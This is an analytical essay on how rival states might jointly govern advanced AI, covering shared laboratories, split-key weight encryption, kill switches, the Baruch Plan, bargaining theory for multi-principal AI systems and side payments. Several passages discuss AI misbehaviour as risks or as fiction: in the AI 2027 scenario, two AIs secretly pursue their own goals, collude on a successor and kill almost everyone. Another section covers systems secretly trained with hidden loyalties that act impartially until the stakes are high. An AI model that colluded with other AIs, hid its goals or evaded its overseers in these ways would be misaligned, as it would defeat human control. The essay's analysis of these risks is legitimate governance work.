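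China could join the AGI project Forethought proposes but would not be a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would not accept it as one. The United States could settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares but could not vote. If they bought the full 23% and only voting shares were counted, the United States would hold at least 52 of every 77 votes, or 67.5%. That would give it a two-thirds majority by itself, but the founders' rule would still require five other founders to agree.

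### If one side seizes the site or copies the model

Votes and vetoes can make it harder for a government to seize the data centre with soldiers or secretly copy the model's weights. For instance, one government could refuse to let the other host all the computers or give more people access to the weights. But votes and vetoes no longer constrain a government that has already seized the data centre or copied the weights.

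A mutual veto gives B more protection than a minority vote, but it can produce deadlock. If work stops whenever the two sides disagree, a state with a secret programme can gain by refusing everything. But if work continues, a state worried about safety has no real veto. Intelsat's 60-day rule was one remedy, but it relied on other members to break the tie. A laboratory with only two members would need an outside arbitrator or a default that both had accepted in advance.

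Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and giving each founder part of the key, so that nobody can use the weights unless two-thirds of the founders agree. The standard way to split a key is a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and there are two founders, A and B, who must both agree. Someone draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives A the point (1, 10) and B the point (2, 13). A line through A's point could cross the axis anywhere, so A learns nothing about the key. With both points, the two can draw the line and see that it crosses at 7. Real systems use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic. To let any six of nine founders recover the key, they use a curve that takes six points to determine instead of a line.

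If A seized the site while the weights were encrypted, it would get the chips but not a working model. However, computers normally have to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls the computers at that point may be able to copy it. Split keys therefore protect a stored model much better than one in use, unless both sides trust the hardware.

Forethought would also give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut down the data centres. It intends the switches and split keys to stop the United States from taking over the project once it has produced AGI. Suppose the project is worth 1, A's agreed share is 0.5, and B's switch destroys everything with probability s if A seizes the project. Seizure is then worth 1 − s to A, so A gains only if the switch is more likely to fail than to work. But if A already had a copy of the weights and enough chips elsewhere, the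 switch would do A little harm. Switches also create a risk of accidental shutdown. If any of nine governments could shut the project down, and each had a 1% chance a year of doing so by mistake, the total risk would be about 9% a year.

Hosting the project in a neutral country would prevent A from seizing it with its own police, though a small host might be unable to resist A's army. Another option is to spread the data centres among several countries, so that if one state seized those on its territory, the others would still have the rest. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written by American officials and scientists in March 1946, proposed something similar for atomic plants (text at Atomic Archive). It argued that seizing a plant would be a clear warning of war and would leave other nations able to respond. A state that copied model weights, however, would not need to seize the site and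 might give no warning.

Staff from both countries could watch for copying, but they would also be best placed to do the copying. If A seized the site, B's staff could slow the work by leaving, but they could not take back what A's staff had learned from them.

Goldstein and Salib regard the spread of knowledge between the two countries as an advantage, since they want both to progress together. This is persuasive while the laboratory lasts, but if it collapsed, whichever side had known less would keep what it had learned. Secrets could also reach countries that had never joined, as happened during the Second World War when Klaus Fuchs, a scientist on the British team at the Manhattan Project, passed information to the Soviet Union. Forethought accepts that involving more countries could make its project harder to secure.

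### The Baruch Plan

Governments came closest to joint control of a decisive technology in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous atomic plant. In June, the American negotiator, Bernard Baruch, presented a harsher version. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with his own plan five days later.

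Baruch and Gromyko argued most openly about the veto. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could block punishment. Baruch wanted to remove that right for atomic violations, and Gromyko insisted on keeping it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) argues that the veto probably had no strategic value. As critics argued at the time, if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without anyone's permission. Baruch may have made it hard for himself to compromise by telling the American public how much the veto mattered, much as the leaders Goddard studied did over territory.

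The order of the steps mattered more. In his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), Baruch said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a system of control was working. The plan also called for an early survey of uranium supplies. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviets had only two cards, their uranium and the secrecy of their research, and that the United States was asking to see both before it decided whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could walk away after the early stages having given up little.

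Baruch's plan required the Soviets to trust the United States to disarm later. Gromyko's plan instead required states to destroy all atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and left each country to punish violators under its own laws. The Americans would therefore have had to disarm first and then trust the Soviets not to build a bomb. In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

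Better terms would probably not have saved the deal. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that Stalin was already committed to building a bomb and that many American officials wanted to keep their monopoly. Any inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to attack the Soviet Union. So the failure is weak evidence against joint control under better conditions. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal military power might have made a bargain easier to find, which fits Goldstein and Salib's case for cooperating while rivals are closely matched.

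If rivals founded a joint AI laboratory before anyone had a decisive system, they would not have to decide who controls such a system during the transition, but they would still have to decide who shares their methods first. If A's leading company went first and the deal collapsed two months later, B would keep what it had learned. The *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* judged that sharing atomic theory might save a rival a year or so, or perhaps no time at all, because building a bomb also took years of industrial work. In AI, saving a rival even a few months could eliminate most of the leader's advantage.

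### Outsiders and the power of the joint body

A US–China laboratory would leave every other country facing a rival with much better AI, the same position that each founder had wanted to escape. Some of those countries have nuclear weapons, and others are essential to the chip industry.

To encourage non-member countries to accept its proposed project, Forethought would offer benefits to those that agreed not to train very large models without permission. They would get limited access to the project's AI, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a combined 10% of the shares. Half of that 10% would be divided equally and half by population, so if 190 countries qualified, each would get under 0.03% from the equal half. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The promise about sovereignty would probably matter more to these countries than the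 money, but it would depend on the members' willingness to keep it. Forethought's Intelsat report leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments once one member had a decisive strategic advantage.

A joint project might also become too powerful for its own members' citizens to control. Forethought wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly on AGI, so that it could slow down at dangerous moments without being overtaken. That monopoly would also remove competitors that might limit the project's power, which Forethought lists among its main doubts about the idea. Forethought replies that governments in a coalition fear being shut out and will insist on checks. It adds that the median leader of a group of democracies is much less likely to want a dictatorship than a leader picked at random.

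The point about the median leader holds only where the median leader decides. With 52% of the votes, the American president could settle ordinary matters alone, so the other founders' restraint would matter only in major decisions. The US–China laboratory would have no median member. Each government could stop the other from taking over the laboratory, but each would have its own version of the model. Neither would have much reason to object if the other used its version to control its own people.

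## Building one AI system to serve rival states

The laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose would give each country its own version of a shared model. The two countries could instead build one system that acts for both of them as its principals, and bargain over its goals. Such a system could in principle consider both sides' wishes in every decision while giving one side's more weight, whereas a vote on a single question goes to one side or the other.

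One reason to build a single system is that two separate ones might fail to strike deals with each other. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that this could happen even if each system obeyed its developers and negotiated better than any person, because training might have given them different ideas of an acceptable deal. A joint system would remove that danger, and Torges thinks an agreement to build one would be harder to go back on. But its builders would have to settle the rival states' disagreements within the system.

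### A weighted compromise

The economist John Harsanyi worked out what such a compromise must look like under three conditions. Each principal judges a gamble by its expected utility, which is the value it places on each possible result, averaged according to how likely the results are. The principals agree on those probabilities. And the compromise is efficient, which means that no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for the other. The system must then choose whatever maximises:

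- w_A × U_A + w_B × U_B

U_A and U_B are the principals' utilities. The weights w_A and w_B are fixed numbers that add up to 1, and neither is negative.

This can be shown on a graph where each policy the system could follow is a point, with its value to A on one axis and its value to B on the other. If the system can pick between policies at random, it can also reach any point on the straight line between two of them, so the points form a shape without dents. The efficient policies lie on the shape's outer edge. At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives the ratio of the weights on A's and B's values.

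A party's share of the benefits need not be proportional to the weight the AI gives its interests. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a robot, owned by Alice and Bob, that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. If Alice's weight is w and Bob's is 1 − w, giving her everything scores 30w, giving him everything scores 30(1 − w), and an even split scores 20. The robot therefore splits the cake evenly whenever Alice's weight is between a third and two-thirds. Raising her weight from 0.4 to 0.6 still leaves her with half the cake, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 gives her all of it.

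If Alice and Bob valued cake strictly in proportion to its size, the robot would give all of it to whoever had more than half the weight. Negotiators can set the weights to any decimal place, but the outcome can still be all-or-nothing, as in a majority vote. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, suggests adjusting the utilities slightly so that the set of achievable outcomes has a curved outer edge, which would let the parties aim at a particular division.

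### Where the weights come from

Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how much weight the system should give each side's interests. A system that served A and ignored B would also be efficient, but as Critch points out, two nations would hardly agree to build it. For both to agree, each has to do better than it would without an agreement.

John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among such deals in 1950. Let d_A and d_B be what each side expects if the talks fail. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome with the largest product of gains:

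- (U_A − d_A) × (U_B − d_B)

Nash proved that this is the only rule with four properties. It is efficient, it treats identical parties identically, it doesn't depend on the units in which anyone measures utility, and its outcome doesn't change when someone removes an option the parties weren't going to choose. Independence from units matters because utility has no natural scale. If A multiplied all its utilities by ten, a system with fixed weights would start to favour A, but Nash's rule would pick the same outcome.

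In the running example, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, and the solution gives A 0.6 and B 0.4, so each gains 0.1. The weights are easier to see if extra resources matter less to a state the more it already has. Suppose the system will divide a stock of resources, and a state's utility is the square root of its share. Without an agreement, A expects a utility of 0.5 and B expects 0.2. Nash's rule gives A 64% of the resources and B 36%, for utilities of 0.8 and 0.6, so A gains 0.3 and B gains 0.4. The matching weights are inversely proportional to these gains, and A's is larger because A has less to lose if the talks fail: 4/7 (about 0.57) for A and 3/7 (about 0.43) for B.

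Other rules also have a reasonable claim to be fair, and they give different answers:

| Rule | A's share | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total utility | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 64% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Equal gains over no agreement | 71% | 0.84 | 0.54 |

All three outcomes are efficient and both states prefer any of them to no agreement, but A will argue for equal gains and B for the largest total. The states then have to bargain over which principle to use. Torges cites evidence that people's ideas of fairness vary with their upbringing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Average offers from Western students were usually 42–48%, while averages across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. These were small games between individuals,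 so they show only that no single division seems natural to everyone.

### Weights that follow predictions

Harsanyi's theorem also requires the principals to agree on probabilities, and rivals often don't. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, and each assigns a utility of 30 to the whole cake and 20 to half. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this second policy in advance, but Critch and Russell prove that no robot that puts fixed weights on Alice's and Bob's utilities can carry it out.

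Their general result is that an efficient system must judge how well an action serves each principal using that principal's own beliefs. It must also multiply each principal's weight by the probability that principal assigned to what the system has since observed. When the principals agree on all probabilities, their relative weights never change, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

Suppose A and B start with weights of 0.5 each. A thinks a certain safety technique has an 80% chance of still working in five years, and B thinks it has a 20% chance. If it does still work, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The weights are then scaled to add up to 1, which gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. If the technique fails, B ends up with 0.8 and A with 0.2.

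Each state accepts this beforehand because it expects to win. A sees an 80% chance of ending with 0.8 and a 20% chance of ending with 0.2, which averages 0.68. B holds the opposite belief and also expects 0.68. With fixed weights, each would have had 0.5. In effect, the system lets the states bet influence instead of money, and any efficient agreement has to include every such bet that both want.

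The weights can change quickly. If A wins a second bet at the same odds, its weight rises to 0.94. With the square-root utilities, B's share of the resources falls from 50% to 6% after the first bet and to 0.4% after the second, and its utility falls from 0.71 to 0.24 and then to 0.06. If B could still get a utility of 0.2 by leaving, it would stay after one lost bet and break the agreement after two. This is the same problem as in Powell's lottery, where the loser would rather fight than accept the draw. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could help negotiations only if the principals remain willing to honour them after the bets are settled.

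The states could set a minimum for each weight, high enough that neither would gain by leaving. This would rule out some bets that both wanted to make, but a smaller bet that both honor is worth more than a larger one that the loser repudiates. They would have to raise the minimum if the losing state's alternatives improved.

The result also assumes that each principal knows what the other believes and still disagrees. But A might suspect that B's forecast rests on secret intelligence, and want to see that intelligence before betting against the forecast. Critch suggests that A could give up some weight in exchange for the information, but leaves the procedure for future work. Critch and Russell also do not model principals that keep acting after the system starts running, and a state that had bet that a safety technique would fail could try to make it fail.

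### A test on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small system of this kind and observed it moving around a grid that represented a frozen lake. One principal wanted the system to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed, while the other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ice would make 20% of moves go astray.

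In the first trial, the ice was not slippery. The system set off towards goal 2, but after eight successful moves it turned and went to goal 1. Someone who expects 20% of moves to fail would put the chance of eight straight successes at about 17%, so from equal starting weights, the first principal's weight would have risen to about 0.86. In the second trial, the ice was slippery and the first move went astray. The first principal had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero at once and the system headed for goal 2. A state that claimed to be certain could lose all its influence in the same way if it turned out to be wrong.

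Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from every position to estimate how well the losing principal expected to do at each step. In the first trial, the loser remained hopeful until the system turned, then its expectations fell sharply. The researchers warn that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

The experiment differs greatly from a treaty between two states. The researchers specified both principals' goals and beliefs exactly, so the system never had to learn what either wanted. Neither principal could quit, lie or interfere. The experiment shows that software can follow the rule in a very simple world, but it doesn't test whether real parties would accept the results.

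Two referees raised related doubts in the reviews that the conference NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper. One suspected that people would often choose a fair agreement over an efficient one that favoured the other side, and both thought the parties might be unable to state their beliefs precisely enough. The doubt about fairness seems especially strong for governments. B's leaders would have to tell their citizens that a powerful system now mostly served a rival because their own officials had made two bad forecasts.

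### Other ways to divide a system's conduct

The two states could each have full control of the system in a separate sphere, so that negotiators don't have to compare or weight the two sides' utilities. The system might follow A's instructions on A's territory and B's on B's, and use a formula to divide resources that nobody owns yet. This works well for things like farming or medicine, where what happens in one country barely affects the other, but badly for security, because a weapon that the system builds in A's sphere can reach B.

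A list of forbidden acts deals with security more directly. The system could refuse to help either state attack the other, disable the other's nuclear forces or change the system's objectives without the other's consent, and otherwise do as each state asked. Rivals who disagree about almost everything might still agree on such a list, since each gives up only what the other fears. But nearly any action carries some tiny chance of harm. If the list forbade every action that might conceivably hurt one state, the system could do almost nothing for the other. The states would have to agree on an acceptable level of risk, and a lower level would be a greater loss to whichever state wanted to do more with the system.

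The principals could also vote on decisions as they arise, though voting between two members has the problems already described for a joint laboratory. Unlike a formula, voting spares them from having to state in advance what they would want in every situation. But governments can't vote on thousands of decisions an hour, so they would still need to give the system some objectives for the decisions they don't vote on. A simple vote also ignores how much each side cares about the outcome.

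Another option is for the system to draw lots at the start and serve only the winner. In the cake example, a fair draw is worth 15 to each person, which is less than the 20 each gets from an even split. The draw would be better only if half a cake were worth less than 15. A single draw also gives the loser good reason to revolt, but the system could make many small draws instead. If it settled 100 equally important disputes separately, with a 60% chance for A each time, A would win between 50 and 70 of them about 97% of the time. Each side would lose little in any one draw, so neither would have much reason to break the agreement over it. This works only if the stake consists of many parts and no single part is decisive.

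Rivals could combine these methods by forbidding certain acts to protect each state's security, using separate spheres for domestic affairs, and settling the rest with weights or small draws. Much less would then depend on the weights, and the losing side would have much less reason to leave the agreement.

### The treaty system in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a 2025 fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes a shared AI system. In one of its two endings, the United States and China each have a superintelligent AI and are rapidly building new weapons. They agree to stop in 2029. The two AIs propose that both countries replace them with a single successor, Consensus-1, which the AIs design together to make America and China flourish, along with everyone else. Each country then installs it, under international monitoring, on all the chips that had run its old model.

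In the story, the deal turns out to be a compromise between the two AIs, neither of which shares its country's goals. Consensus-1 inherits both AIs' goals, has no rival left to restrain it, and kills almost everyone in 2030. The monitors could see that the new model had replaced the old ones, but the people involved had relied on the old models to design it and could not tell what its goals were.

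This is fiction, so it is not evidence of how likely such an outcome is. But it illustrates a danger that Harsanyi, Critch and Russell exclude from their theorems by assuming a system that pursues whatever objectives its principals agree on.

In the AI Futures Project's fictional variation *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), an American and a Chinese AI form their own alliance. They merge into one entity made of hundreds of thousands of copies of both, so that neither can betray the other. An online discussion of the piece describes Consensus-1 as enforcing a treaty with separate spheres. It would stop one AI from using more than 25% of the resources in space and another from using more than 50%, leaving the rest to people.

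The treaty in *AI 2027* is fictional, and its creators don't recommend it. Rodriguez and Cox describe the group's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as its account of what should happen instead. In it, the United States and China make a verified deal to slow down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of safety work. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes a report that also calls for a "verified slowdown", with "multiple companies across multiple countries" developing AI gradually. This approach is closer to Torges's alternative, in which developers keep separate systems but make them compatible.

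### Vague terms and disputed meanings

Diplomats often reach agreement by choosing words that each side can read in its own way. In a 1972 joint communiqué, the United States acknowledged China's position that Taiwan is part of China without endorsing it, and both governments have accepted that ambiguity for decades. An AI system acting for both governments could not preserve the ambiguity, because if Taiwan asked to buy air defences, the system would have to help, refuse or do nothing, and each of these would favour one side.

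The states could try to settle every such question before building the system, but they would then have to resolve disputes they have so far postponed. They could let the system interpret vague terms itself, which would give great influence to whoever trained it. Or they could have it stop and ask both governments whenever a term was unclear. If the governments disagreed, the system would do nothing, which would help whichever side prefers the status quo.

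In *AI 2027*, the specification for an American company's AI is vague about whose orders it should follow, though it seems to put the company's leaders at the top. A committee of ten to twenty executives and officials later takes control of the document, and every member must approve any change. Two rival states could adopt this unanimity rule more easily than they could agree on the original text. But if each side can veto changes, early mistakes become very hard to correct.

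### Hidden loyalties and unreliable alignment

B also has to believe that the system will do what the text requires. One government, or a few people on the project, might secretly train it to favour them. Such a system could act impartially for years and favour them only when the stakes were high, so a good record would be weak evidence that it was impartial.

In the square-root example, an honest system is worth 0.6 to B and no agreement is worth 0.2. If a disloyal system would leave B with nothing, B should accept only if it thinks the chance of disloyalty is below about 67%. If B would also lose its independence, an outcome it values at −1, it should accept only if it thinks the chance is below 25%. The more power the states give the system, the more certain each must be that the other hasn't corrupted it.

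Both sides could choose staff, inspect the training data and test the finished model, but these measures won't help much unless researchers can tell what goals the model has. In the scenario *AI 2027*, methods that expose an AI's own hidden goals also make it harder for people to plant secret loyalties in it. If this is true of real systems, the rivals share an interest in such research even before they agree on anything else.

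The same methods would help with the more basic problem of alignment, getting a system to pursue the goals its principals intend. Critch and Russell call this "already a very difficult" problem for one principal. A weighted compromise can't be more accurate than the system's model of each side's wishes. If it modeled A's wishes better than B's, perhaps because more of its training text came from A's country, it could serve A better even if no one planned it.

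Sharing a system has mixed effects on the danger of losing control. If every system has an independent 10% chance of going badly wrong, the chance that at least one of two separate systems will fail is 19%, compared with 10% for a single shared system. But if the shared system fails, there may be no other system strong enough to stop it. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether a working system could contain a faulty one, which nobody knows.

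### Parties who exaggerate

Nash's rule gives more to a state that would do well without an agreement, so each side has a reason to exaggerate how well it would do alone, as Critch notes. If A convinced B that it could get 0.6 rather than 0.5 without an agreement, A's share of the resources would rise from 64% to 69%. If A claimed 0.8 and B claimed 0.65, no division would satisfy both claims, even though many divisions would leave both states better off than they would really be without an agreement.

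DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists the specification of a jointly trained successor among the things advanced AI systems might bargain over. In the model, each side can bind itself to a bargaining strategy before talks begin. For example, it might demand everything if it can prove the other side would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. If the two sides lock in incompatible demands, such as 50% and 70%, the talks fail and each falls back on its alternative to a deal. Better technology for making binding promises could therefore make it harder to agree on a shared system, because the parties could also use that technology to bind themselves to excessive demands.

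A party can also exaggerate how much it cares. If the robot gives Alice and Bob equal weight, it splits the cake, because half a cake is worth 20 to each of them and a whole cake is worth only 30 to either. If Alice says that a whole cake is worth 45 to her, the robot gives her all of it. If Bob says the same, the robot no longer splits the cake and has no reason to prefer either of them. A coin toss would then be worth 15 to each, so both would have lost 5 by lying. Putting everyone's utilities on a common scale, with no agreement at 0 and total victory at 1, would prevent this exaggeration, but each side could still misstate how it values the outcomes in between.

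False forecasts are less of a problem. One of the NeurIPS referees liked the shifting weights because a principal that reports beliefs it doesn't hold is likely to lose influence when events go against them. Suppose A thinks an event is 80% likely, B reports 50%, and they start with equal weights. A can expect a final weight of 0.55 if it reports 80%, but only 0.54 if it claims to be 99% sure. Claiming 83% would raise A's expected weight very slightly, so complete honesty isn't the best policy under this rule, but large lies would lower it. Events would not test a state's claims about its wishes or its alternatives in the same way, and those claims determine the starting weights.

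Torges expects that developers would usually find it easier to agree on common standards than to build one system, and he knows of no case of rivals merging their projects purely to solve a coordination problem. He also thinks that competing national projects might be far more reluctant to join forces than companies concerned about everyone's future. States might begin with something narrower, such as a web security system shared by several nations, which is one of Critch and Russell's examples. Those nations would want mostly the same thing from the system, and any of them could return to its own if the shared one performed badly. Neither would be true of a shared system that controlled their armed forces.

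## Side payments, linked issues and early deals under uncertainty

Rivals who can't agree to share control of advanced AI might still be able to trade it. One state could keep the leading programme while the other gives up its own in return for money, technology or a concession in another dispute. In the running example, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so A can take the whole stake and pay B anything between 0.3 and 0.5. This assumes that B values the payment as much as A does, is certain to receive it and can't use it against A.

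### When a payment settles a dispute

Suppose each unit A gives up is worth only half as much to B as to A. B then needs more than 0.6 to prefer the deal to war, and A will give up no more than 0.5, so they fight. A payment can also be worth more to B than to A, which makes a deal easier. Running a medical model for B's hospitals, for example, might cost A very little. But as Dennis and colleagues point out, many AI benefits may spread through ordinary markets anyway, and A can't secure restraint by offering something B would get without a deal.

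The order of the exchange matters too. If B has to shut down its programme first and thinks there is only a 50% chance that A will pay afterwards, a promise of 0.5 is worth 0.25 to B, which isn't enough. If A pays everything first, B can take the money and continue its programme.

A payment can also backfire by making B stronger. Suppose A pays B 0.4 in chips, and the chips raise B's chance of winning a war from 0.4 to 0.7. War is then worth 0.6 to B, so B can keep the chips and still demand 0.6 of the stake. The 0.4 left to A would only offset the chips it gave away, so A would have done better to fight at the start. Money could have the same effect more slowly if B can turn it into weapons.

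A state that concedes to a rival may want compensation for the harm to its reputation as well as for what it gives up. Todd Sechser (2010) suggests that strong states' threats against much weaker ones often fail because the weaker state fears the reputation it would get by giving in. The stronger state can offset that harm with a side payment or a smaller demand, if it recognises it. A government that offers only the market value of a rival's AI programme might therefore be offering too little.

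### Trading one dispute for another

Issue linkage replaces the payment with a concession in another dispute. It has a reputation as a form of pressure. President Nixon, for instance, got Japan to accept limits on its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which American forces still occupied. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) observed that most well-known cases looked like attempts to use power in one area to get more in another. They argued that linkage could also work like ordinary trade, with each side giving up what it values less.

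Here is an invented example for AI:

| Concession | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| B stops its largest training runs | +5 | −4 |
| A limits its missile defences | −3 | +6 |
| Both together | +2 | +2 |

B won't stop its training runs for nothing, and A won't limit its missile defences for nothing, but both gain from the exchange.

Adding more issues doesn't always help. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, shows that an extra issue can create a range of acceptable deals, widen it or destroy it. Suppose B also insists that A stop selling arms to Taiwan, which would leave A 8 worse off and B 3 better off. The whole package would then leave A 6 worse off and B 5 better off. No payment from B could make it acceptable to both, because A would lose more than B gained. Larger packages also take more time and information to negotiate. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous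 Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, say the early writers on linkage recognised this drawback.

Morgan (1990) argues in *Issue Linkages in International Crisis Bargaining* that the success of linking issues depends on the issues and the states involved. In the table, the exchange works only because A and B rank the two issues differently. If A valued its missile defences at 6 instead of 3, it would refuse the exchange because it would lose 1 overall.

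Bargaining over two issues can also make a rival's claims more informative, as Trager (2011) finds in *Multidimensional Diplomacy*. A government usually learns little when a rival claims to care deeply about something, because the rival would say so even if it were false. But suppose China cared more about Taiwan than about leading in AI. If it falsely claimed that it would fight over both, it might lose the chance to get what it wanted most without a conflict, so it would have some reason to admit which issue mattered more.

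For a long time, the evidence that linkage works came from a few case studies. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, compared successful and failed negotiations over European alliances between 1860 and 1945, and found that offers to link trade to an alliance made agreement more likely. But states discussing an alliance already want to cooperate, so the finding is weaker evidence about rivals.

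### The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in nuclear-armed states within a decade. There are nine today, although about 40 countries could build the weapons. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from GovAI, credits part of this restraint to an exchange in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The nuclear powers agreed to share civilian nuclear technology, and the other signatories agreed not to build bombs.

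By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should stop the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that didn't have it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. Some could have built weapons fairly soon, and they wanted guaranteed access to civilian technology. The superpowers revised the draft to add a commitment on civilian technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. Article IV commits its members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

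Historians disagree about how much the offer mattered. Dane Swango argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that joined, and that it also helped some that stayed out. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was still essential to winning over the states that had to give something up. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers made the connection more explicit by requiring recipients of nuclear assistance to join non-proliferation agreements.

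The payment was also risky, because civilian nuclear knowledge helps a country build a bomb. Some research finds that countries that received assistance were more likely to seek and acquire nuclear weapons, though one of those studies also finds that joining the treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a continuing debate about whether the whole arrangement has done more harm than good. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, concedes in The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction* that the arrangement failed to stop several countries, but calls it "one of the last points of stability that we have".

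The treaty shows that states will sometimes accept technology in return for strategic restraint. It is weaker evidence about a bargain between the United States and China, because the superpowers kept their own weapons and offered technology to weaker countries, some of which had a nuclear ally to protect them.

### What rivals might exchange over AI

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, a post by Michel on the Effective Altruism Forum (17 August 2024), suggests that the United States could give competitors specialised AI systems for defence if they credibly agreed to stop certain high-risk development and not to steal American model weights. The United States could also offer money, monitored access to its best models, or promises not to build AI with certain offensive abilities.

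Michel doubts that such benefits would persuade China to end its most advanced AI work. China might worry that the United States would break its promises and leave it with little in return. The United States might therefore have to share power as well, for instance by giving China a veto over some uses of the leading system. China could also stop its programme without dismantling it, so it could restart if the United States cheated.

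Paying states for restraint could encourage them to build up the programmes they hope to be paid to limit. Michel warns that governments might speed up their AI work to improve their bargaining position. Building up a programme for this purpose can also endanger the state that does it. According to The Economist, Iran boasted of having everything it needed for a bomb and asked the world to believe that it would never build one, a strategy Grossi deplores. The United States and Israel later attacked Iran.

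American companies control the leading models and collect most of the income, so the US government may have to buy any benefits it wants to offer a rival, or force the companies to provide them.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a club of countries instead of a payment to one rival. Members would regulate their most advanced AI to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits widely and keep high-risk AI away from countries outside the club. They could choose benefits such as cheap access to models, computing capacity or cash. A country that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and software. The threat is credible because the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contribute over 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

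This offer would probably appeal most to countries with no realistic chance of leading in AI. China already faces restrictions on chips and, as O'Keefe notes, is trying to make its own, so the threat of exclusion would matter less to it. O'Keefe leaves open whether non-democracies could join. He also warns that a badly designed scheme could let a member leave with the chips and model weights it had received, which would strengthen a future rival.

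The United States already makes smaller bargains of this sort with partners. CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, recommended offering other countries useful AI applications so that they would want less frontier computing power of their own. It also recommended attaching safeguards to Gulf data centres so that the host countries couldn't overtake the United States. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) credits AI with bringing Israel and Qatar into the same American-led diplomatic framework within 48 hours. But joining a framework with the United States is much easier than making a strategic concession to it.

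The Carnegie Endowment (2025) connected American rules on chip exports with leverage in bilateral deals. An obvious deal with China would be for the United States to allow more chip sales if China accepted inspections and a limit on its largest training runs. However, large sales could more than double China's compute, and the United States couldn't take the chips back if China broke the limit, whereas it could cut off rented computing power.

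Taiwan is harder to include in a deal. Any concession that gave China influence over the island could also give it influence over the factories that make about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, which would shift power in AI itself. Taiwan's people might also resist a settlement they had no part in making.

Limits on weapons look more promising, because they address the main thing a state behind in AI has reason to fear, which is losing its deterrent. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty so that each would remain vulnerable to the other's retaliation. A similar limit today would help China keep its deterrent even if it fell behind in AI. The United States would have to agree to stay vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and both sides would need to extend the limit to new technologies that could also defend against missiles.

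### Paying with knowledge instead of money

Stafford and Trager also built a model of a race in which the leader can share what it learns. In each round, two states decide whether to spend 1 on research. Research may lead to a discovery, but it may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery could produce "transformative AI". The first state to reach it receives a benefit in every later round, and the other suffers a loss. Before that point, a discovery that only the leader knows is worth more to the leader than one that both states know.

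Under one possible deal, state A leads and state B does no research. Whenever A makes a discovery, it gives B an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If A withholds a discovery or B starts researching, both return to racing permanently. B gives up its chance of winning but gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for the research. A is sure to win, and both suffer fewer accidents because only A is experimenting.

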